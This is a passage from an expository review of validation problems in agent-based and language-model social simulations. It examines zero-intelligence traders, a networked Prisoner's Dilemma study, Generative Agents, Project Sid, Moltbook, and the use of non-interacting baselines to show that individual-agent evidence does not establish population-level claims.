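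Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject this conclusion. Gode and Sunder had described the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market enforces. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that an auctioneer does not know what a good is worth to a buyer and has no reason to stop anyone from overpaying, so refusing a losing trade is the trader's own rational decision. They seem right, and the table supports them. The two random populations traded under the same auction rules and differed only in how they chose prices, yet their efficiencies in the fourth market were 48.8% and 98.2%.

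Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converged. In their comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a model with simple learning. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, had already shown that the random traders' average price can differ from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric. So the random traders' markets resemble human markets in efficiency but not in prices.

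The remaining evidence is still enough to reject the reverse inference, from a market's efficiency to how its traders behave. An efficiency of 99% could come from students pursuing profit or from programs drawing random numbers. The price record would help to tell them apart.

Simulated auctions are another example of the atomistic fallacy. In a 1990 tournament among 30 trading programs, the winning program let the others negotiate and jumped in when a bid and an asking price came close. The organisers later let successful programs multiply at the expense of the rest. Once most programs used the winner's strategy, the market's efficiency was low. A program that profits from other traders' negotiations does badly when few of them negotiate, and no test against a mixed field would have shown this.

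Whether better agents improve the market can depend on its rules. In Gode and Sunder's auction, each trade cancels all outstanding bids and asking prices, so traders whose offers were not accepted can draw new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* examines the same kind of market without these repeated draws. Avoiding losses is then no longer enough for high efficiency, and traders that learn do much better than random ones. Learning makes the market slightly less efficient when the repeated draws are allowed.

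### Cooperation that looks human from a distance

Unlike Gode and Sunder's traders, language-model agents are usually meant to resemble people, which makes it more tempting to treat a match in collective behaviour as evidence about individuals. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in one case, using detailed data from an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a network.

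In each round, a player either cooperates or defects and collects a payoff from every neighbour. Two cooperators earn 7 each. A defector earns 10 from a cooperator, who gets nothing, and two defectors both get nothing. The researchers put language-model agents in the same networks with the same payoffs. Each agent's prompt listed what its neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round. The researchers labelled the options "green" and "brown" so that the language model would be less likely to recognise the game and rely on descriptions of it in the training data.

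Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first tried nine language models on a lattice, a regular grid with 625 players who had four neighbours each on average. Cooperation levels differed markedly between models. For the rest of the study, they used the model closest to the human totals, a version of Llama 4. With this model, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people. It also reached similar levels on the lattice and on an irregular network where players had 2 to 16 neighbours, again matching the human result.

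The match was loose even at this level, since average cooperation on the lattice was 29% for the agents and 37% for people. Some agreement in the totals was to be expected, because the researchers had selected the model for its fit to them. They had not selected it for its fit to individuals, so they could test whether a model that fits the totals also fits individuals.

It mostly did not. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated and the standard deviation of that share across players. In the rewired networks, players got new neighbours every round.

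| Network | Average, people | Average, agents | Standard deviation, people | Standard deviation, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Irregular | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, rewired | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Irregular, rewired | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

Some people consistently cooperated and others consistently defected, whereas nearly all the agents on the lattice cooperated at about the same rate. Varying the randomness of the language model's replies or giving the agents different personas did little to change this, and agents running on another model, Qwen3, were also too uniform.

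The irregular network is the exception, with nearly the same spread for agents and people. But distributions with similar standard deviations can still differ. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how far, on average, individual cooperation rates would have to shift to reproduce the human distribution. On this network, the distance was 0.091 for the agents and 0.074 for hypothetical players who decided every round by a weighted coin toss. Those players had an advantage because their coins were weighted using the human average, but this is still a poor result for agents meant to stand in for people.

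The decision rules differed as well. The researchers estimated how likely a player was to cooperate, given the player's own last move and the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. Among lattice players who had just cooperated, the agents' probability of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. Among those who had just defected, the agents' probability of cooperating moved in the opposite direction from people's as the share of cooperating neighbours rose. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random reduced the 40-point gap to about 26 points.

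Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that a match in the totals may be informative for forecasting under nearly the same conditions, but not for understanding how people would respond to a change. The slopes are opposite, so if a policy made some players more cooperative, their defecting neighbours in the simulation would react in the wrong direction, even if the simulation had tracked average cooperation well beforehand. The study covers one game and one human experiment, so it shows that a simulation can match the totals without matching individual behaviour, but not how often this happens.

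### When agent-level evidence is enough

Evidence about agents can settle a claim about a population if the agents do not interact. When a thousand agents answer a survey separately and agent $i$ says yes with probability $p_i$, the expected share of yes answers is the average of the $p_i$. A researcher still has to know who is in the population, because testing a few agents reveals little about others with different personas.

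Some interactions are harmless too, because their effects add up in a simple way. Suppose that each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion $x_i$ with a weighted average of everyone's opinions:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Each agent updates its opinion by taking a weighted average of opinions, using weights that sum to one. If the weights each agent's opinion receives, including from the agent itself, also sum to one, every agent has the same total influence. The population's average opinion then never changes, so the initial opinions determine it, whatever the network looks like. How far apart the opinions end up also depends on the network, because two groups that never hear each other can stay apart forever.

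Influences do not simply add up when people have thresholds. A person with a threshold of two ignores one rioter but joins two. Testing that person with one rioter at a time would show no influence, so one-to-one measurements can mispredict how a group behaves.

Even when effects do not simply add, it may be possible to derive the population's behaviour from the agents' rules. Granovetter's equation does this for a crowd in which everyone sees everyone else, if the whole distribution of thresholds is known. Sunder and Gode did something similar for their random traders, calculating the expected efficiency of a very simple auction with one buyer and one seller who ought to trade and any number of others who ought not to. Expected efficiency never fell below about 80%, and the worst case improved when there were fewer of the others. They then compared the predictions with more realistic simulations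 and concluded that their surprising result followed from how random bids and offers meet under the auction's rules.

Derivations like these start from agent-level evidence but add the rules of the auction or the pattern of who sees whom. They also need checking, because a small error in an assumption can greatly change the prediction. Granovetter's equation would often have predicted that a riot would fail in Macy and Evtushenko's slightly erratic crowds when in fact everyone eventually joined.

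### The case for building good agents first

Many developers nevertheless begin with the agents, for good reason. The agents' rules help determine the outcome, and bad rules can ruin it. The nine language models in the cooperation study played the same game on the same lattice and produced very different populations, so the choice of model mattered.

Faults are also easier to find in one agent than in a thousand. Blando and colleagues found counting errors in their smaller language models. In a full simulation of Schelling's model, those errors could have left households in the wrong place, and a researcher might have mistaken the result for a social phenomenon. Evidence about individuals also helps researchers choose between rival sets of rules, a use Epstein recommends.

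But an agent has to be good at whatever the claim depends on. A trader that avoids losses may be good enough for a claim about market efficiency, while a study of price movements needs one that learns. Believability is a particularly weak guide. Li and Tao point out that many decision rules can produce equally plausible text, and that an agent that is consistent in a short exchange may still drift in a long one or respond unrealistically to incentives. An agent can also explain convincingly why it cooperates and still react to its neighbours in the wrong direction.

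The most useful agent tests therefore examine the responses that affect other agents, in situations the simulation actually produces. Developers cannot fully know these situations in advance, but they can record them during a trial run (for example, a player's neighbours have all defected for ten rounds) and then present them to single agents and to people.

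## How published studies have moved from agents to systems

In an ordinary agent-based model, agents that behave as intended are a minimum requirement. If a simulated household moves when it should stay, the programmer fixes the bug and doesn't report the fix as a finding about segregation. Language-model agents are harder to get right, so researchers report at length that theirs remember, plan and stay in character. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) argue in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that papers often then treat these results as evidence about the population. They call this a category error, and it is an instance of the atomistic fallacy.

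They came across it while grading 15 papers on simulations with language models, and they name four in which it was most marked:

- In SpeechAgents, software could transcribe the agents' spoken output back into much the same text. The paper's claim was about how people communicate in groups.
- In S³, a simulated social network, agents wrote posts whose emotions and attitudes matched those of individual users. The claim was about opinion dynamics and cascades of information.
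- In a study of news diffusion, agents shared news in line with their personalities and friendships. The claim was about realistic patterns in the spread of fake news.
- In a study of fake news, agents could reason about a false story and pass it on. The claim was about how such stories spread and how collective opinion forms.

The gap is widest for SpeechAgents, since clear speech has little to do with group behaviour. The criticism of S³ is more debatable. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) notes that the S³ paper also measured how information, emotions and attitudes spread, and compared the simulation with real social-media data. If S³ is at fault, it is for relying too much on its agent results.

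### The Mechanism Plausibility Scale

Zhao and colleagues distinguish such claims by describing a model in terms of four components: the simulation, a target phenomenon, the modeller's intent and the evidence. Each level of their scale requires one more component. They follow an imaginary simulation of opinions on a social-media platform through all the levels, and fill in a checklist for one other example at each level.

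Level 0 requires only a simulation. Agents post, reply and share freely, and the researchers observe them. Although its rules are exact, the Game of Life belongs at this level because it is not meant to reproduce any particular pattern.

At Level 1, the researchers define a target precisely enough to tell whether it has occurred, and the simulation produces it. For example, they might define polarisation as a clustering of sentiment scores, adjust the simulation until clusters appear, and report that human raters find the arguments believable. This shows generative sufficiency, but the clusters could still come from the prompts, the network, the recommendation algorithm or some combination. The checklist example is an invented benchmark in which language models play poker and the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

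Level 2 adds a hypothesis about how the target arises and a mapping from parts of the simulation to parts of the world. In the imaginary study, agents respond to posts they agree with, and the feed amplifies those posts. Researchers can now sensibly ask what would happen with a different feed. Schelling's model is at this level. Its hypothesis is that mild preferences are enough for segregation, but its thresholds do not come from any survey.

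Level 3 adds evidence. In a study of polarisation, for example, researchers take the agents' starting opinions from polls, copy a real platform's ranking method, and show that polarisation falls when they turn the amplification down. Another example is Epstein's Anasazi model, which used tree rings and soil analysis to reconstruct harvests. The only level above this is Level Ω, a complete explanation, which no model can reach.

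A low level is not a bad grade. A Level 0 sandbox is fine if its authors present it as a sandbox.

The scale grades how well a simulation explains something in the world. Such an explanation need not involve agents affecting one another, so the scale also does not test for emergence in the sense used here. The Anasazi model reaches Level 3 with the hypothesis that a changing environment reduced the population, which could happen even if households did not affect one another.

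The scale was hard to apply. Two reviewers scored the 15 papers independently, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.207, where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. When they scored the agents and the population separately, agreement rose to 0.503 for the agents but only to 0.255 for the population, perhaps because the papers had defined their agent-level targets more thoroughly. After discussion, the reviewers placed nine of the 15 populations at Level 3, including those of the two news studies that Zhao and colleagues had singled out for conflation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that almost any evidence had been enough to qualify, and they now offer the scale as a checklist. Its most useful question is whether the evidence could, in principle, disconfirm the hypothesis. For example, showing that an agent remembers its friends could not disconfirm a hypothesis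 about polarisation.

### Generative Agents: the interviews

The best-known simulation of this kind is Smallville, a game town whose 25 characters ran on a 2023 version of ChatGPT. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the characters and the town separately, so it is easy to see what each evaluation supports.

Park and colleagues evaluated their characters by believability, an idea from animation and games, where designers want to create an illusion of life. They compare their agents to Disney characters. Believability is itself the goal in a game, but in social science it can only stand in for something else, such as accuracy.

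After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed the characters. There were 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflection. One was "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" Each of 100 raters watched a replay of one character's life and ranked five sets of answers by believability. Four sets came from the full agent and from versions with less access to its memory. The fifth came from a crowdworker who had watched the same replay and answered in character. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into TrueSkill ratings, a system designed for ranking video-game players:

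| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No access to memory at all | 21.21 |

The paper reports a gap of eight standard deviations (d = 8.16) between the full agent, which rated best, and the worst agent. In TrueSkill, the standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating, not how much answers vary, and it shrinks as rankings accumulate. With the system's default settings, a gap of this size would mean that raters prefer the full agent to the worst one in roughly nine comparisons out of ten, which is a clear win but less overwhelming than eight standard deviations sounds.

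The agent was also rated more believable than the crowdworkers. They were not experts and had little reason to try hard, but they were real people, so the result shows that a believability rating does not measure how close a response is to what people actually say.

More importantly for claims about the town, the weaker versions were never run in it. They answered interview questions from memories that the full agents had collected. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate simulations would have diverged, making the answers hard to compare. The design suits an interview study, but a study of the town would need to measure that divergence. Without that measurement, nobody can say whether reflection or planning affected the gossip, the friendships or the party.

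### Generative Agents: the town

The population results come from a single reported run, which took several days and cost thousands of dollars. At the start, only Sam knew he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café where she worked.

| Measure | Start | End | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who know of Sam's candidacy | 1 of 25 | 8 of 25 | News spread through conversation in this run |
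| Agents who know of the party | 1 of 25 | 13 of 25 | The same |
| Network density | 0.167 | 0.74 | More pairs came to know of each other, by talking or merely by being nearby |
| Invited agents who attended | – | 5 of 12 | Some agents acted on an invitation, or were there anyway |

The spread of news is the strongest result. For every agent that claimed to know, the researchers found the conversation in which it had heard. Each item began with one agent, so without conversation the counts would have stayed at one, apart from lucky guesses. This is good evidence that interaction produced the outcome, and it does not depend on the believability ratings. But one run cannot show whether 8 and 13 are typical, or whether news of the party reached more agents than news of the candidacy because Isabella meets customers all day.

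Network density is the share of possible pairs in which both agents know of each other. With $V$ agents and $E$ such pairs,

$$\eta = \frac{2E}{V(V-1)}$$

Of the 300 possible pairs among the 25 agents, the number acquainted rose from about 50 to 222. Park and colleagues describe this as the formation of relationships. However, the program records every agent within view in the observer's memory, so two agents may know of each other only because they use the same shops. The measure is also unlikely to fall over two days, because it would fall only if agents failed to recall others they had known.

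Attendance is harder still to interpret. Of the seven invited agents who stayed away, three mentioned other commitments, and four said they were interested but had not planned to come. Isabella had been inviting her café's customers, and the paper does not report how many characters are in the café at five o'clock on an ordinary day. With only five guests, even one or two regulars who would have been there anyway would make a difference. Attendance may also partly reflect the language model's tendency to agree, which would lead agents to accept invitations in any simulated town. The paper reports that the agents were overly cooperative, and that Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion, even for a Shakespeare reading or a networking event at her party.

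Believability also influenced which patterns the paper presents as emergent. As some characters learned about a bar, they began having lunch there instead of at the café. Nobody had scripted this or the party, but Park and colleagues list the bar lunches among the errors because they had intended the bar for get-togethers after lunchtime.

Park and colleagues call the social behaviours "emergent rather than pre-programmed", which is a fair description of how the news spread. They never offer the interview ratings as evidence of that spread, and Zhao and colleagues do not include the ratings among their four main examples. A later project, Affordable Generative Agents, used similar interviews. According to Larooij and Törnberg, it concluded without a quantitative comparison that its cheaper agents were not obviously less believable.

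### Project Sid: roles, taxes and religion

A year later, Ahn, Becker and colleagues at the company Altera made much larger claims in *Project Sid* (2024). They put agents into the video game Minecraft and reported progress towards an AI civilisation, with populations of "10 – 1000+" agents. Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the game server and left some agents unresponsive, so the largest population they analysed had 500.

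*Project Sid* tested single agents by placing 25 of them too far apart to meet. After half an hour, each had gathered 17 different kinds of item on average. Under the same conditions, 49 agents gathered about 320 kinds between them in four hours, a third of all the kinds in the game. That total describes a population, but interaction contributed nothing to it, so *Project Sid* is right to report it under individual progress.

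The experiments on specialisation do involve interaction. Thirty agents with the same personality and the same goal lived in a village for 20 minutes, with three runs per condition. They settled into different roles, such as farmer, miner and guard. Without the module that lets agents keep track of what others intend, roles neither lasted nor differed much. This experiment compares whole populations, which *Generative Agents* does not do. But removing the module takes away part of each agent's reasoning as well as part of its contact with others, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Roles may also have lasted partly because the prompt tells agents to keep their current subgoal until they have achieved it.

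The paper's best evidence comes from an experiment on taxes. Twenty-five agents lived under a constitution that set a 20% tax on their belongings, while three others campaigned for higher or lower taxes. Halfway through, the agents voted on amendments. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the vote cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. Over four runs per condition, payments rose with pro-tax campaigners and fell with anti-tax campaigners. When the researchers kept the constitution fixed, payments stayed the same, which suggests that campaigning worked only by changing the law.

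This shows that a few agents can change what the rest do. It is less clear how, because the campaigners also gave feedback to the agent that drafted the amendments, and could have influenced the ballot that way without persuading any voters. Also, when agents pay the rate that a written rule demands, that is mainly evidence that they follow instructions.

The section on religion is weaker. In the single 500-agent run, 20 priests were prompted to convert others to Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers counted an agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent that said it had no wish to become a Pastafarian would therefore count as a convert. An agent planning dinner might count too, because a language model can mention pasta without hearing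 about it from another agent, which was not true of the news about Sam. Converts could not lapse under this scheme, so the steady increase that the paper reports was partly a result of how conversion was defined.

Near the end, the researchers concede that agents trained on existing human knowledge cannot simulate how democracy or money first emerged. This is hard to reconcile with their discussion section, which less accurately presents the simulations as a way to understand how "complex institutions and ideologies emerge".

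### What the surveys counted

The most careful survey is by Larooij and Törnberg, who searched Scopus in March 2025, found 209 papers, followed up references, and kept 35 in which language-model agents interact and the aim is to simulate human social behaviour. They sorted the papers into nine categories by what each simulation was meant to reproduce, and a paper could fall into several. One person did all the coding. Of the 57 classifications, 34 concern individuals, such as their conversations or decisions, and 23 concern groups.

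They found that 22 of the 35 papers rely mainly on subjective validation, and that 15 use nothing else. Zhao and colleagues overstate this finding by citing it as 22 papers that use believability, because the subjective category also includes papers that compare their results loosely with a familiar social pattern, such as echo chambers. Judgement by people or language models is a main method in 12 papers, comparison with familiar patterns in 14, and comparison with human data in 12 (some papers have more than one main method). So about a third of the papers rely on something like a believability rating.

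Larooij and Törnberg give several reasons to distrust such ratings. Untrained people are poor at telling machine-written text from human text, while language models tend to favour their own output. In measured comparisons, language models write longer, politer and more articulate messages than people do, even where raters notice nothing wrong. A more basic problem is that ratings often concern the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a recommendation algorithm affects a social network, what the agents share and how they respond to what they see matter, and their prose style hardly does.

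Most of the 35 studies also report a single run, partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that at June 2025 prices, a run with 100 agents and 100,000 calls to a language model cost \$5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and \$100 with a stronger one. A systematic exploration with 1,000 runs would then cost \$5,000 or \$100,000. (They give the second figure as \$500,000, which doesn't match their own prices.) Many groups could not afford that, but ten repeats on the cheapest model would cost \$50, so cost is not always a good reason to report a single run.

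In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) examined more than 60 papers from 2023 to 2025 that mention emergent behaviour. They report that "only a few" define clear metrics for it, while most describe the most notable behaviours in words. They give neither an exact count nor their criteria for a clear metric, so the finding is more an informed impression than a statistic.

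They also criticise *Generative Agents* for never defining emergence formally. They are right, although it does define and measure three population outcomes. They call the results of *Project Sid* primarily observational, which is a fair description of the 500-agent run but not of the tax experiment, which had repeated runs and a frozen constitution.

None of these surveys reports how often papers infer a result about the population from evidence about individual agents. Zhao and colleagues highlight four cases among 15 papers, but they did not set out to estimate a rate, and all 15 come from the 35 papers that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed. The surveys do show that weak validation was common in work published up to early 2025.

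### Exploring before measuring

La Malfa and colleagues set out the main reply to their own complaint. Open-ended simulations are meant to produce behaviour nobody predicted, and it is hard to choose a metric for something before seeing it. Other sciences also treat emergence as something to observe. Biologists recognised it by studying flocks and ant colonies, and economists by studying market crashes.

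This is a good reason to begin with observation, as Schelling did by moving counters around by hand, but it doesn't justify stopping there, especially for people who run simulations. Biologists can't rerun a flock of starlings with the birds unable to see one another, but in a simulation that change may take a few lines of code. A researcher who notices something interesting in one run can also define a measure for it and apply it to new runs.

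A simulation can be useful without being validated. Zhao and colleagues describe a year-long project in which researchers built simulations together with a university's emergency planners. The planners distrusted the predictions even when the agents were believable. But a simulated evacuation that went wrong in an unrealistic way prompted them to mention things they knew but had not yet said, such as the need for wheelchair ramps. Larooij and Törnberg likewise suggest that generative models may be most productive in the early stages of theorising.

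A single exploratory run is enough to show that something can happen, for example that news of the party reached 12 other agents through conversation. It can also suggest a hypothesis or expose a fault in the design. It cannot show what usually happens, or that interaction caused a pattern the agents might have produced separately. Forecasting the effect of a policy requires still more evidence because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, anyone who tests a policy in a simulation implicitly claims to know which parts of it cause the outcome.

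Often a narrower claim solves the problem. *Project Sid* states that its agents "specialize autonomously and creatively". The experiment supports a narrower claim, roughly that in three runs of 30 agents, lasting and varied roles appeared when the agents kept track of one another's intentions, but not when the researchers removed the module that let them do this.

### Signs to look for in a paper

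A quick check is to cross out every result about single agents and see what still supports the claim about the population. For the party news in Smallville, the evidence is all still there. For SpeechAgents, going by the description above, there would be very little. Certain phrases and figures suggest that the check is worth making:

- "The agents are capable of" followed by something only a population can do, such as developing a culture. The evidence may turn out to be a test of one agent.
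- "Spontaneous", "autonomous" or "without any user intervention". These words rule out a script during the run, but they do not rule out instructions in the prompt or habits that every agent brings from its training.
- A single phrase that covers both levels, such as "believable individual and emergent social behaviors" in the abstract of *Generative Agents*. Each half needs its own evidence.
- "Realistic" or "human-like" dynamics, where the only judges were people or language models reading the agents' messages.
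- A very large effect size or a tiny p-value close to a claim about society. It may belong to the interviews, as the 8.16 does.
- An ablation, meaning an experiment that removes part of the agent, in which the only thing measured afterwards is the agent's answers.
- Error bars that cover agents instead of runs. In the tax experiment, some of the confidence bands cover 25 taxpayers within one run, and others cover four runs. Agents that influence one another are not independent observations, so a narrow band across taxpayers does not show that the next run would look similar.
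- A count that cannot go down, such as the number of agents that have ever used a word.
- A percentage with no range and no number of runs.
- A large number of agents in the title or abstract. A single run with 500 agents is still one run.

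## Comparing the population with agents that do not interact

Most papers on generative agents report what the agents did together, but not what the same agents would have done without interacting. A non-interacting baseline shows this by keeping the agents, model, prompts and events the same and removing the influence between agents. If the outcome looks the same without that influence, the simulation provides no evidence that interaction produced it.

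### Running the comparison

1. Choose the system-level measure before running anything, for example the share of agents using word A after 50 rounds. Someone who looks at the runs first can pick whichever of a dozen measures happens to differ.
2. List every channel through which one agent can affect another. Messages are the obvious one, but vote counts, rankings, shared resources and published averages also count.
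3. Build the baseline by cutting or shuffling whatever passes through those channels. Leave the model, prompts, personas and shared events as they were.
4. Run both versions many times.
5. Compare the whole distribution of outcomes, treating each run as one observation. A simple method is to relabel the runs at random as "interacting" or "baseline" many times, and see how often the relabelled groups differ as much as the real ones.

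Cutting messages is simpler than shuffling them, but it may change more than the agents' influence on each other. An agent with an empty inbox gets a shorter prompt and has nothing to reply to, which alone may change its behavior. Shuffling avoids this by giving each agent as many messages as before, but from somewhere else.

The replacement messages should come from other runs. If 90 of the 100 agents in a run say A, a random message from that run will probably contain A too, so shuffling within the run leaves much of the influence in place. Each agent should also get its own mix of messages from several other runs. If all 100 agents read the transcript of one other run, they could all move towards the same word because of that transcript, without having affected one another.

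### A worked example

Suppose that 100 agents each choose word A or word B with probability one half. If $N$ agents choose independently and each picks A with probability $p$, the share choosing A varies from run to run with a standard deviation of

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If 100 agents each choose A independently with probability $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation of the share choosing A is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Most runs therefore end with between 40% and 60% of agents choosing A.

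If the agents instead talk until they all use the same word, and A and B are equally likely to win, the share choosing A is 100% in about half the runs and 0% in the rest. Every run is 50 points from the average, so the standard deviation is 50 points. The average share is 50% with or without interaction, so a paper that reported only the average would show no effect of interaction.

Partial agreement lies in between. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two agents' choices across runs, then

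$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 5 points to 16.5. Even a correlation of 0.01, which nobody would notice by watching two agents, raises it to about 7. Twenty runs of each version would often be too few to detect a difference that small, but a hundred would usually be enough. Interaction can also reduce the spread. If agents avoid the more crowded option, the share will stay closer to 50% than if they chose independently.

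### Agreement without influence

Agents that run on the same language model may agree only because they share its biases. If the model is biased toward word A, so that each agent picks it 95% of the time, about 95 of 100 agents will agree in every run without interacting.

A shared prompt can have a similar effect. Suppose every agent reads the same news item at the start of a run. In half the runs, the item makes each agent 90% likely to choose A, and in the other half, 90% likely to choose B. The agents' choices are now correlated across runs, even though the agents still ignore one another.

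| What happens in each run | Average share choosing A | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choose independently, with no preference | 50% | 5 points |
| Agents influence one another until all use one random word | 50% | 50 points |
| Agents choose independently, but the model prefers A | 95% | 2 points |
| Agents choose independently, but a shared news item favours A or B | 50% | 40 points |

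Agents influence one another only in the second row. Someone who compared the last row with the 5 points expected from coin tosses would wrongly conclude that they do so there too. A proper baseline uses the same model and the same news items, so its standard deviation would also be 40 points, and the apparent effect would disappear.

Careful design can remove some shared preferences in advance. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), agents choose among meaningless five-letter labels, and the program shuffles the order of the labels at every query. The prompt does not mention other agents, a reward or a goal of agreement. A language model could still prefer some strings of letters to others, so a baseline with agents that do not interact is still worth running.

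Agents that guess at random are a poor substitute for that baseline. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports a near-zero copying rate for random guessers in a spatial search game, and the highest rate for language-model agents. But the language-model agents also tended to start from the same place, which random guessers do not, so some of the overlap counted as copying may have come from the model rather than from interaction.

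Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how much of an apparent consensus comes from the model. They had pairs of agents discuss twelve topics for five rounds, from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each agent started with an assigned opinion between −2 and +2. In simplified form, their equation for how agent $i$ changes its opinion after hearing agent $j$ is

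$$\Delta x_i = \alpha\,(x_j - x_i) + \beta\,(b - x_i)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the interaction, $b$ is the model's default opinion on the topic and $\beta$ is the pull towards it. (The full equation lets these effects fade over time and adds two further biases, towards agreeing with any statement and towards the first opinion expressed.)

Suppose two agents start at −2 and +2. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and no pull towards a default, they move to −1 and +1. If they instead do not interact and are pulled towards a default of 1.5 with $\beta = 0.5$, they move to −0.25 and 1.75. The gap between them halves from 4 to 2 in both cases, even though the agents interact only in the first. The midpoint stays at 0 in the first case but moves towards the default in the second.

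In most of the six language models that Brockers and colleagues tested, the model's default opinion mattered more than the interaction. Opinions usually converged after one round on a point specific to each topic, which largely matched the model's opinion when prompted alone. Their estimates of these effects depend on using the right equation, whereas a baseline that replaced the partner's arguments with unrelated ones would not.

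### Moltbook, a population that nobody can rerun

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities. People set up the agents, mostly with OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on its owner's computer. Within days, people reported that agents had founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos against humanity, and many took this as evidence of an emerging AI society.

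Moltbook is a live platform whose agents have different owners, instructions and language models. Outside researchers can't rerun February with the comments hidden from the agents, so they have had to build substitutes for a non-interacting baseline from the recorded data.

The agents also share instructions, because each one regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared 41 archived copies of the platform's instruction files and found six changes over the 40 days their data covers. After one change set limits for newcomers, the average number of actions on an agent's first day fell from 33 to 4. Thousands of agents changed their behaviour together, most likely because of the new rule rather than influence among them.

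Shared instructions may also explain patterns that look more social. One community, m/general, held 63% of all posts. Agents might have posted there because others did, but it was also the only community named in the code examples in every archived copy of the instructions. Many agents also wrote about "my human". In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) traced the phrase to the platform's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

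Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. When the instructions banned cryptocurrency promotion in m/general, the daily number of such posts there fell by 83%. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that all posting there had dropped by about 80%, so the ban may have had little to do with the decline in promotional posts.

### Whether agents changed one another's posts

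Li, Li and Zhou (2026) come closest to a baseline comparison in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They define socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond any drift it would show anyway. Their data cover 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning to measure how similar two posts were.

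They first checked whether agents wrote more of what had earned votes. They divided each agent's posts into successive groups of, for example, ten. In each group, they took the 30% of posts with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest, and measured whether the next group was closer to the high-scoring posts and further from the low-scoring ones. For the baseline, they shuffled the scores within each group, which kept any drift in the agent's writing but broke its link with the votes. The real and shuffled results overlapped almost completely, and both centred on zero.

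They then tested whether agents became more like the posts they commented on, typically by comparing the 20 posts before a comment with the 20 after it. The baseline used a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on. This controls for shared events, since two agents writing about the same news would become more alike anyway. Again, they found no measurable influence.

Finally, Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations.

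These results count against strong mutual influence, but the voting test may not have been very sensitive. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, more than half of all posts on Moltbook received no upvotes. If most of an agent's ten posts have the same score, dividing them into successes and failures is close to random even before the scores are shuffled. The commenting test needs a long history on both sides of a comment, so it covers only prolific agents. Both tests also measure only posts, so they would miss any adaptation in an agent's comments.

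Li and colleagues also found that the average content of a day's posts soon became almost constant, while individual posts remained very different from one another. Independent posting would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the society was settling down. An average over tens of thousands of unrelated posts is stable for the same reason that the standard deviation in the word example falls from 5 points to 0.5 with 10,000 agents instead of 100.

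### Whether people were behind the posts

Owners on Moltbook can also tell their agents what to post, which complicates the comparison. Ning Li tried to detect this from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake up on a schedule, every four hours or more in the early version, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap.

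The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over 14 days. Li could classify only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, which left out 82% of all agents. Of those classified, Li counts the 15.3% with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with one above 1.0 as human-influenced. Li also looked for the earliest posts on six viral themes, and none came from a clearly regular agent. Talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular posters.

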